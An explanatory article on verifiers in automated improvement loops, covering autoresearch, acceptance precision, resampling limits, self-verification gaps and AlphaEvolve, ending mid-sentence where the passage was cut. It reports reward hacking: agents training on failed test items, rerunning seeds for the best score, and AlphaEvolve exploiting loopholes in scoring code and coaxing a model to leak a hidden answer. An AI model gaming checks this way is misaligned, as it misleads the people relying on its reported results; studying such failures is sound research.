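# Verification versus generation in automated improvement loops: types of verifier and how each fails

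## How propose-and-keep loops work and what a verifier does

An automated improvement loop proposes a change, checks whether it helped, keeps it if it did, and starts again from the result. The loop can work on a computer program, an AI model, a mathematical proof or a consumer product. A candidate is a proposed change or answer that the loop may keep or discard, and the verifier is whatever decides or scores whether a candidate is good. Google, Microsoft and other companies have used such loops for years to tune machine-learning models, mostly generating candidates with random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Language models that write working code have since made candidates easier to produce and far more varied, and a loop can now try hundreds of changes in a weekend. The loop keeps whichever changes the verifier accepts, so the quality of the result now depends more on the verifier.

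### A small complete example

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, released in March 2026, implements a propose-and-keep loop in three files. It lets a coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, experiment overnight with the training of a much smaller language model. One file holds the data preparation and evaluation code, which the agent may not edit. Another, train.py, holds the small model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains plain-text instructions written by a person.

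In each round, the agent edits train.py and runs it. The script trains the small model for five minutes and then computes its validation loss in bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that was not in its training data. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and starts the next round from it. Otherwise, it reverts the edit. About twelve rounds fit into an hour and about a hundred into a night. Because every run gets the same five minutes, a change to the model's size can be compared directly with a change to its learning rate. However, the loop finds the best recipe only for one machine and one time budget, and scores from different machines are not comparable.

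Jeremy Kahn reported in the Fortune article *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The newsletter writer adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that the time this model needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The same pattern has worked on quite different problems. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that started from a stub that did nothing and built a text-alignment program for recordings of Quran recitation. The winning program outperformed a pipeline that engineers had refined for months by about ten times on data outside the search, and it replaced that pipeline in production.

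### The parts of the loop

Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, wrote Karpathy's procedure down as a formal algorithm. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, used it to search for better ways of combining economic forecasts. Both versions have five parts:

- The proposer produces candidates. Here it is the agent together with its written instructions.
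- The candidate is one edited version of the script.
- The verifier runs the candidate and returns a score.
- The acceptance rule turns the score into a decision. Here the rule is to keep the candidate if it beats the best score so far.
- The memory consists of the current best script and a log of every attempt, including the failures, which the agent reads before it proposes again.

The verifier and the acceptance rule are separate, and designers can change one without changing the other. Given the same scores, a rule that requires a larger improvement accepts fewer bad candidates but also rejects more good ones. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) argues that designers have put nearly all their effort into proposers and left the acceptance rule at "keep it if the score went up".

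In autoresearch the verifier is a short training run. Other loops use a mathematical checker, which confirms each step of a formal proof, or executable tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected one. A benchmark scores a candidate on a fixed set of tasks, and a simulator tests it in a model of the physical world. Human reviewers or another language model can judge candidates, and a company can release a change and measure what its users do.

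### The score and the intended goal

The intended goal is what the people running the loop want, which can differ from what the verifier measures. Karpathy wanted better ways to train language models. His verifier measured the loss of one small model after five minutes of training on one graphics processor. The speed-up on the larger model is good evidence that many of the 20 changes served the goal as well as improving the score. But a commenter in a Hacker News thread posted by simonpure pointed out that the last "kept improvement" on Karpathy's chart only changed the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, from 42 to 137. Changing the seed can lower the loss in one run, but nobody learns anything about training from it.

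Reward hacking is raising the measured score without advancing the intended goal. The term doesn't necessarily imply intent to cheat. An agent can do it while following the loop's rule exactly, for example by trying a new random seed and keeping it because the loss was lower.

In Shin's experiment, the score was an imperfect measure of the forecast accuracy he wanted and did not measure whether the agent followed his instructions. He told the agent to find a rule for tuning one particular forecasting method, without combining that method with others. The score was forecast error on data up to 2016. Three independent searches, totaling 661 experiments, produced rules with errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than that of a simple average of the forecasts. Shin then scored the three winning rules once on data from 2017 to 2025, which he had assembled only after the searches ended. Two still beat the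 simple average, by 5.5% and 19%, and the third did 9% worse. The best performer in both periods came from a search that had departed from the assigned method and built a ranking-based combination. The search that stayed closest to its instructions produced the rule that did worse than the average. With only 36 quarters of later data, these differences are statistically weak.

Karpathy wrote that agents can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". A metric can be efficient to evaluate and still not measure progress toward the goal, which is one reason people choose problems for these loops carefully. Anthropic set teams of agents to work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It chose a problem with a numerical measure of success, which most alignment research lacks.

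### False acceptance, false rejection and precision

A verifier errs when it accepts a candidate that does not meet the intended goal (a false acceptance) or rejects one that does (a false rejection). How much trust an accepted candidate deserves depends on both error rates and on the proportion of candidates that were good to begin with.

Let p be the share of good candidates, s the chance that a good candidate passes, and f the chance that a bad one passes. Out of N candidates, pN are good, and psN of those pass. The other (1 − p)N are bad, and (1 − p)fN of those pass. Acceptance precision, the share of accepted candidates that are good, is therefore

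precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Take a verifier that looks excellent, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.01, and give it 10,000 candidates:

| Share of good candidates (p) | Good candidates that pass | Bad candidates that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The verifier is the same in every row. Good candidates become rarer as a task gets harder, so an acceptance that deserves confidence on an easy task may deserve little on a hard one. The formula can be rewritten to give the odds that an accepted candidate is good, which equal p/(1 − p) multiplied by s/f. In the example s/f is 90, so an accepted candidate is more likely good than bad only if more than about one candidate in 91 is good. Halving the false acceptances would double these odds, while eliminating every false rejection would raise them by only a ninth.

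Measured values of p are often low, and they fall as a run goes on. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace. *Rehearse* (2026) reports a gentler decline in the logs of another system, AutoSOTA. The share of changes that improved the metric fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onward, and the average gain from successful changes shrank from 3.6% to 0.3%. These improvements were judged by the score, so some are presumably false acceptances.

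A false acceptance rate (f) of 1% is optimistic for a check that trains a model only once. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an independent study of a similar training-speed task, which used 693 runs of unchanged code to estimate that a single-seed check would count about one useless change in seven as an improvement. With f at one in seven, s still 0.90 and 10% good candidates, precision is 41%. (The three numbers come from different settings, so this is only an illustration.) *Who Moved the Frontier?* also measured the noise in a version of autoresearch for Apple computers. When the same recipe was retrained with different seeds, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte. Halving the model's depth setting improved the loss by about nine times that amount, and halving the batch size improved it by about three times. Noise of this size would hide small late improvements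 but not large early ones.

### Why more sampling does not raise precision

When p is low, one option is to keep generating until something passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first titled "Inference Scaling fLaws") showed that there is a limit to how much this helps. Let a = p·s + (1 − p)·f be the chance that any one candidate passes. The chance that the first k − 1 candidates fail and the next one is good and passes is (1 − a)^(k−1) · p·s. Summed over all k, this comes to p·s/a, which is acceptance precision again. In the middle row of the table, a hundred tries give an 85% chance that something passes, but what passes is good only 48% of the time, however many tries are allowed.

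The argument assumes that the candidates are independent draws for the same task and that p, s and f stay constant. A proposer that learns from its rejections can therefore escape the ceiling by raising p. The argument also assumes that the procedure takes the first candidate that passes, rather than ranking several passing ones, and that f is above zero. With a proof checker that never passes a wrong proof, f is zero and there is no ceiling, so one can sample until a proof passes. False rejections do not affect the argument much. They change the level of the ceiling through s, but when f is zero and s is above zero, they only increase the number of samples needed.

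The value of f depends on the generator as well as the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues collected programs from models of varying ability on two sets of coding exercises, used the original tests as the verifier, and then ran the passing programs through much larger test suites. Weaker models' passing programs failed the larger suites more often. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also cut off their decimals, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For several weak models, the programs that passed were less accurate than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, and more sampling could not have closed that gap.

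When a workload mixes easy and hard tasks, allowing more tries per task lowers precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values measured for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each try has a 0.87 probability of being correct on the 58% of tasks that are easy, and 0.13 on the 42% that are hard. The verifier passes every correct program and one in four incorrect ones. With one try per task, 56% of tasks get a correct accepted answer and 11% get a wrong one. With unlimited tries, the figures are 72% and 28%, so precision drops from 84% to 72%. Most easy tasks have an accepted answer after a try or two, so nearly all later tries go to hard tasks, where a passing answer is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.7 to 2 times the reward for a right one, the best number of tries is three or fewer, even when computation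 is free.

Retesting the same candidate, rather than drawing new ones, can raise precision. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a loop that reruns its few best candidates on fresh random seeds and reports the average of the reruns instead of the original best score. If a candidate must pass two tests with independent errors, s becomes 0.81, f becomes 0.0001, and precision in the middle row rises from 48% to 99%. Retesting helps only with errors that vary from run to run, so a test that never includes a decimal number will pass the faulty program every time.

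### What changes when the check sits inside a loop

In a loop, unlike in a single check, an accepted candidate becomes the incumbent, the version that later candidates modify and must beat, so a mistaken acceptance carries over into later rounds. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared what AI research agents concluded from their experiments with the logged results. On a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, only 16% of the experiments that agents read as improvements had beaten the best result so far. On a set of chip-design tasks the figure was 29%. In the training contest, 60% of follow-up experiments (194 of 324) built on a false improvement. These results show how quickly later work builds on a mistaken acceptance, but they may overstate the error of a loop with a strict acceptance rule, because the agents were judging noisy results themselves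 and not applying a fixed rule.

A loop can also keep accepting candidates after the good ones have run out. If p is zero, precision is zero for any verifier that ever passes a bad candidate. Shawn tested this by having a separate language model edit the instructions given to small language models, one edit per round. The loop kept any edit that scored higher on a reused set of 40 problems, and Shawn audited each decision on 120 fresh ones. When Shawn planted one large improvement, 30 to 42% of the accepted edits were false. With no large improvement available, the loop still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100% were false. The weakest model ended 4.9 percentage points below its starting score.

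Selection makes the problem worse because, among candidates of equal merit, a loop tends to keep the one that the verifier overrates (the selection effect). Hu and Tang point out that later candidates must then beat the incumbent's lucky score rather than its true quality, so one false acceptance may cause a series of false rejections. They call this lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

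Unlike luck, a systematic flaw in the verifier persists from one evaluation to the next, so a proposer that reads its own log can find the flaw and exploit it repeatedly. Shi and colleagues looked for this in 91 runs in which agents had ten hours to improve a small language model's performance on a given test. Two of the agent models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, accounted for 24 instances of reward hacking. In 22 of them, the agent followed much the same routine of running the test, reading which items the model got wrong, writing training examples that covered those items, and running the test again. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models rarely hacked the reward, and when they did, they mostly reran one recipe under several seeds and kept the best score. The rate also varied greatly by task, with 10 of 14 runs flagged on a test of calling software functions and none of 15 on a set of competition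 mathematics problems.

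## Whether judging is easier or harder than generating

A propose-and-keep loop is worthwhile when checking many candidates takes less effort than producing one good candidate directly. People who build these loops often justify them by saying that "verification is easier than generation". Whether that is true depends on the task, where the candidate came from, and what the judge receives along with it.

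### The case that judging is easier

A person solving a sudoku may have to try many arrangements of digits, but anyone can check a finished grid by confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. Factoring is a more extreme case. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), John D. Cook imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and giving someone only the product. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

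Computer scientists describe the difference between checking a solution and finding one with two classes of problems. Roughly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between verifying and generating is the computation that the search requires.

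The same asymmetry appears outside mathematics. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) observes that people miss many bugs in code but can usually confirm one when shown the faulty line and an input that triggers it. People can also tell who is winning a match they could never play in, or choose between smartphones they could never build. Leike proposes having one language model look for flaws in another's work, so that a person only has to confirm them. In an early test, people found more flaws in summaries with the help of model-written critiques, though Leike calls the effect subtle. He concedes that there are some exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that the model looking for flaws might not find every bug.

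In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the asymmetry into a prediction. His "verifier's law", from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check in this sense:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
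- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

Karpathy's autoresearch loop only partly meets these conditions because each check takes five minutes and noise in the result can hide a small improvement. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs by guess and check.

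Wei also describes tasks for which the asymmetry disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people. Preparation can make some tasks easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough test suite does much the same for a coding exercise, but someone has to write the key or the tests first.

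Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them so far. He adds that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. Researchers therefore chose these benchmarks partly because they were easy to check, so models' success on them is weak evidence about other tasks.

### The halting example and the replies to it

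John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar objection to the slogan that verification is easier than generation. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so complexity theory supports only the narrower claim that, among those problems, checking is easier than solving.

Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do, but deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible. To see why, suppose a judging program always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a second program that applies the judge to its own code, then runs forever if the verdict is "halts" and stops if the verdict is "never halts". The judge would be wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

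Several commenters objected that Wentworth had compared writing one program of one's own choosing with judging every possible program. The one-line program is as easy to judge as it is to write. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the example of a person who is asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and can make one twelve inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a theory of what "tall" means, but the judge can ask for a taller pile instead. In the same way, a judge can reject a program whose halting depends on some deep question of logic and ask for one that obviously halts.

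Wentworth replied that this policy can fail when the proposer is an adversary. An adversary looks for candidates that seem clear but are bad, so the judge sees no reason to send them back. He traced the difficulty to requiring the judge to be right about every candidate, including those designed to fool it. He also thought everyday experience was misleading, since people mostly outsource work that is easy to check. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error.

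Christiano answered that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result. He applied the slogan a second time, much as Leike does, arguing that finding a security hole is hard but confirming a correct report of one is easy. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth said people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any proves little. Christiano disagreed, because one can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and because in software an attacker can confirm a flaw by breaking in. He had looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the trick once someone explained it. Another commenter thought this missed the harder task of showing that no bugs are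 left, which finding and fixing them one by one never does.

A commenter offered a more technical correction, noting that P and NP classify problems and that each problem allows many proof systems, or rules for what counts as evidence for an answer. With a fixed proof system, producing a proof can be easier than checking one. But if people may choose any valid proof system, checking never has to be harder than generating. Suppose an algorithm finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. A new proof system can then leave the "proof" blank and have the checker run that algorithm. Checking in the new system takes no more computation than generating did in the old one.

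In practice, the difficulty of judging depends largely on what the generator hands over. Another commenter gave the example of a semiprime, the product of two primes. It is easy to make one by multiplying two large primes, but a judge who sees only the product would have to factor it. If the generator also hands over the two factors, the judge can quickly check that they are prime and that they multiply to the product. Likewise, no method can decide for every program whether it computes a given function, but checking a formal proof that a program does so is routine.

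The halting example shows that judging can be harder than generating when the judge must handle any candidate and receives nothing else. Christiano's reply shows how a judge can avoid the worst of this difficulty by rejecting any candidate that is unclear. In the precision formula, the judge accepts a lower s (the chance that a good candidate passes) to get a much lower f (the chance that a bad one does). This policy fails if every good candidate is unclear, or if the proposer gets better at making bad candidates look clear. The exchange did not settle how often either happens, which is an empirical question.

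Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find it worse than it should be in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. One critic replied that this is evidence against judging being easy, but not against it being easier than generating, because a buyer who misses a refrigerator's flaws still could not build a better one. A loop can therefore save work because judging is easier than generating, yet still accept bad candidates because the judge misses their flaws.

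### What makes a candidate hard to judge

The most basic difficulty in judging is a goal that nobody has stated. Wentworth says he could not write a test that identifies the best refrigerator for him, because he does not understand his own values well enough. Faster computers would not help, because there is no procedure to speed up. A commenter contrasted this with counting all the solutions of a logical formula, where a working procedure is easy to describe but takes far too long to run. Software has a milder version of the problem, since Wentworth argues that specifying in a formal language what outsourced code should do often takes as much work as writing the code.

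*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that the studies finding verification easier than generation all gave the judge a standard to apply. In the paper's own tests, language models had to write the standard themselves by listing the acceptable answers. They left some out, with no sign that the list was incomplete. A verifier built from such a list would reject any acceptable answer missing from it.

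Delayed effects are a separate difficulty. In the diet example the goal is clear, but the evidence takes years to arrive, and a loop that runs a hundred rounds a night cannot wait for it. Even when the evidence arrives, it may not show what caused the result. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each build one part of an expensive product, which fails at launch. The person who made one connector cannot tell whether that connector was at fault. A loop that bundles many changes into one release faces the same problem.

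Claims about all inputs are hard to check even when the goal is clear and the result is immediate. One successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that has survived many attacks may still be vulnerable to one nobody has tried. Engineers often get around this by restricting the candidates. For example, harmful code is hard to rule out in raw HTML, the code of web pages, so many websites only let users post in a simpler format that cannot express most of it.

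Even a judge that is quick and accurate on each candidate can have too many to check. If a fraction p of candidates are good and the judge passes a fraction s of the good ones, it must examine 1/(p·s) candidates on average to find a good one. If one in a thousand is good and nine in ten good ones pass, that is about 1,100 candidates, or more than 18 hours at a minute each. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, says that AI systems already produce more code than people can thoroughly review.

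Finally, selection puts pressure on whatever errors the judge makes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a formula for a simple case. Suppose a loop draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, and the score has correlation ρ with true quality. Measuring both in standard deviations from their averages, the expected quality of the winner is

ρ · E[max_N]

where E[max_N] is the expected value of the highest of N scores. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, a verifier with ρ = 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the gain that a perfect verifier would have. The winner's score averages E[max_N] while its quality averages only half of that, so half of its apparent lead is error, however many candidates the loop draws.

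This case is benign because more selection always helps at least a little. It assumes that the verifier's errors follow the same pattern among the top candidates as everywhere else. The paper contrasts it with 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, who optimized a language model against a fixed, learned measure of quality. The score on that measure kept rising, but true quality peaked and then fell.

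### Two quantities called the generation-verification gap

How much does a model gain by judging its own answers? Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, give a precise definition. Let G(y | x) be the probability that generator G gives answer y to question x, and let J(G) be the average true value of its answers, which is simply its accuracy when answers are right or wrong. A verifier V assigns each answer a weight w(x, y), and the reweighted generator G_V produces answers in proportion to those weights:

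G_V(y | x) ∝ G(y | x) · w(x, y)

verification gain = J(G_V) − J(G)

In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers that the verifier accepts and 0 for the rest, so the gain is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Song and colleagues illustrate this with five answers to a question about babysitting pay. Three of the five are correct, an accuracy of 60%. The verifier accepts three answers, of which two are correct, an accuracy of 66.7%, so the gain is 6.7 percentage points. Filtering helped even though the verifier rejected one correct answer and accepted one incorrect answer.

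For a single question, the accuracy of the accepted answers is the acceptance precision from the previous section. Subtracting p and simplifying gives

gain = p(1 − p)(s − f) / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

so the gain is positive whenever good answers are more likely to pass than bad ones. That is a low bar. The verifier in the previous section's table, with one good candidate in a thousand, has a gain of about 8 points even though 92% of what it accepts is bad.

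Song and colleagues call this quantity the generation-verification gap, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the term in much the same sense. Other papers use the name for something else. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the selection shortfall, which is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among K samples, minus the share for which the verification method selects a correct one. A large verification gain means that the verifier is useful, whereas a large selection shortfall means that it often fails to select a correct answer when the samples include one.

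A single experiment can measure both the selection shortfall and the verification gain. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain had models answer each of 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, eight times and then pick the best of their own answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one on only 41.9%, a selection shortfall of 12.8 points. Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of the possible improvement from sampling. If that improvement is measured from single-try accuracy, then that accuracy was about 35% and the verification gain was about 7 points.

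### What models gain from their own verdicts

Song and colleagues measured the verification gain for several families of open models. They took 128 answers to each question from a model and had the same model judge each answer once. On grade-school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing under nearly any method of judging, although they got a fair number of answers right. Larger models had a higher relative gain, which is the gain on each question divided by the room left for improvement. (A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.) When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gain rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in training, while the absolute gain showed no such trend.

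Pairing different models as generator and judge separated the judge's skill from the difficulty of the answers. In the Qwen-2 family, accuracy rose by 21.6 points when the largest model judged the smallest model's answers, but by only 2.3 points when the largest model judged its own. When the smallest model judged the largest model's answers, accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

On some tasks, filtering helped almost no models. On 3,610 trivia questions, the Qwen-2 models' accuracy ranged from 6.5% to 41.5%, but every gain was below one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model has either learned such a fact or not, so judging adds little information. The Sudoku result was more surprising, because Sudoku is the standard example of a puzzle that is easy to check. Even on a four-by-four grid, only the largest models gained. The biggest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added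 17 points, while the three smaller ones gained essentially nothing. A few lines of ordinary code could have checked every grid perfectly, so a task can be easy to check in principle and still be hard for the particular verifier in the loop. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues similarly that, to the extent that language models retrieve approximate matches from their training, results from complexity theory about how hard checking is are irrelevant to them.

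When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, the gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in a large number of tries, perhaps because they had filtered out rare but correct answers.

*The Future of Facts* complicates the result on trivia. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could recall it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. After training replaced a fact with a new version, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted both it and the new one as correct. A model used as a verifier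 in this state would accept outdated answers.

The same study tested GPT-5.4 on the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model recalled the right score about half the time. When given a proposed score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to confirm their version, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. It accepts both in 10% of cases and neither in the rest. More reasoning made no meaningful difference to overall accuracy in either recalling or judging scores.

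Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong scores from outside, while Song and colleagues, who found near-zero gains, had each model judge its own wrong answers. This difference probably explains why the results look inconsistent. A model has some tendency to accept a wrong answer it has just produced, which probably makes the mistake harder for it to catch. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to a loop where the same model proposes and judges.

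### Where the good answers are lost

Jain's results suggest that models fail to select many of the good answers they generate. When he had a model from another company choose instead, a more capable verifier raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points compared with self-selection, and a less capable one lowered it by 2.3. These differences are weak evidence because, on 86 problems, they amount to three more solved and two fewer. Jain also concludes that the shortfall grows as models get better at generating, because the stronger of his two generators had the larger shortfall, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

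A selection shortfall alone doesn't show what needs fixing. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) breaks down the failures of a small coding model that generated up to 500 programs per task and used model-written tests to choose among them. The table, derived from the paper's figures, shows the percentage of tasks in each category for four sets of programming tasks.

| Task set | Correct program chosen | Tests could identify one, but the selection rule missed it | Tests could not identify one | No correct program generated |
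|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 57.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7 | 7.0 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

On LiveCodeBench, the main problem was generation: even a perfect verifier would have raised the success rate only from 26% to 43%. On BigCodeBench, correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the tests. Better tests would have helped, but a better way of interpreting the existing test results could not have distinguished these programs.

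### How the problem, the generator and the verifier matter

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but they were not consistently better at rejecting wrong ones. One likely reason they accepted fewer correct answers on hard problems is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Their own solution is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, and they then reject a correct answer because it differs from theirs.

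The strength of the generator mattered most for false acceptances. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so the false acceptance rate f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if the verifier had accepted every correct solution, its approval would have multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by about 3 for the weak generator and only 1.2 for the strong one. Errors from weak models were easier to detect because these models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

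A loop that improves its proposer may therefore make its verifier less effective, even if the verifier stays the same. The same effect can make a weak generator look better than expected. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

Zhou and colleagues also found that models better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers, but the relationship was strong only for problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of s and 1 − f, which is 0.5 for guessing) leveled off at about 0.65 however capable the verifier was. These were mostly open models from 2024 and 2025, and the exact rates have probably changed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern with stronger models judging individual steps of difficult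 mathematical solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's, and was worst at catching errors in its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports more generally that verification helps less as the solver and verifier become more alike.

Newer models can also fail by being too strict. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compared how well models wrote and judged proofs for the same 31 advanced problems. Skill at writing proofs barely predicted overall skill at judging them (a rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical ordering), but it was closely related to skill at rejecting invalid proofs (0.78). GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was good at writing proofs and rejecting invalid ones, but it also rejected many valid proofs, which lowered its overall score as a judge. In a loop that can keep sampling,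 rejecting a valid proof is a less harmful error than accepting an invalid one.

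## Mathematical checkers: AlphaEvolve and machine-checked proofs

Mathematics comes closest to having a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. A short program can confirm that a proposed arrangement of spheres has no overlaps, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, without relying on a model's judgment. These checks can still fail, usually because the condition they test differs slightly from the one the mathematician intended.

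### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a propose-and-keep loop from Google DeepMind for problems whose solutions a program can score. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns its score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
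2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for changes to the parent.
3. It applies the changes and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
4. It stores the new program with its score. High scorers become parents in later rounds, though the database also preserves some variety.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (November 2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known results on most of the problems and beat them on several. On average, setting up a problem took at most a few hours.

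AlphaEvolve usually evolves search procedures. Each one gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. A single slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches through millions of objects. To look for a general pattern instead, the researchers asked for a program that builds a solution for any size n and averaged its scores over many sizes.

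Most of the problems ask how large or small some quantity can be, and one example is enough to prove a bound in one direction. An arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere proves that the maximum is at least 593, so the evaluation function only has to check one object at a time correctly. Proving that 594 is impossible would take an argument about every arrangement, which AlphaEvolve is not designed to produce.

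### Scores better than possible

Even this modest requirement was hard to meet. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the evaluation code instead of finding genuine solutions. This happened on the first problem they tried, where the code scored each candidate function by numerically approximating an integral. Because the search could propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the approximation and received an impossibly high score.

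Another case concerned graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of them. Graphs with many edges must contain many triangles, and the task was to find the lowest possible density of triangles for each density of edges. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, each giving one point on a plot. The scoring code joined neighboring points with straight lines and gave a better score for a smaller area underneath. But the true curve bulges upward in places, and a straight line across a bulge runs below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as it could, which made the area smaller than the true minimum. Every graph was valid, but the scoring code wrongly treated everything on a line between two achievable points as achievable.

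The repair used the known facts that the curve never falls from left to right and that its slope never exceeds 3. From each point, the new code drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve cannot lie above any of these lines, so the area under all of them is at least the true area. With this score, the search converged on the correct curve.

In both cases the authors could recognize the error because the score beat a known limit. On a problem with no known limit, the same kind of error could be mistaken for a discovery.

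Some of the loopholes did not involve numerical approximation. In a guessing game, the evolved programs could send questions about a hidden function to a cheap language model. The search found phrasings that made the model reveal the function, so the researchers restricted its answers to "yes" and "no".

### A condition tested at finitely many points

Georgiev and colleagues list one loophole that arises when a condition must hold everywhere but the code tests only some points. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the checker tests it only at multiples of some spacing h. Consider

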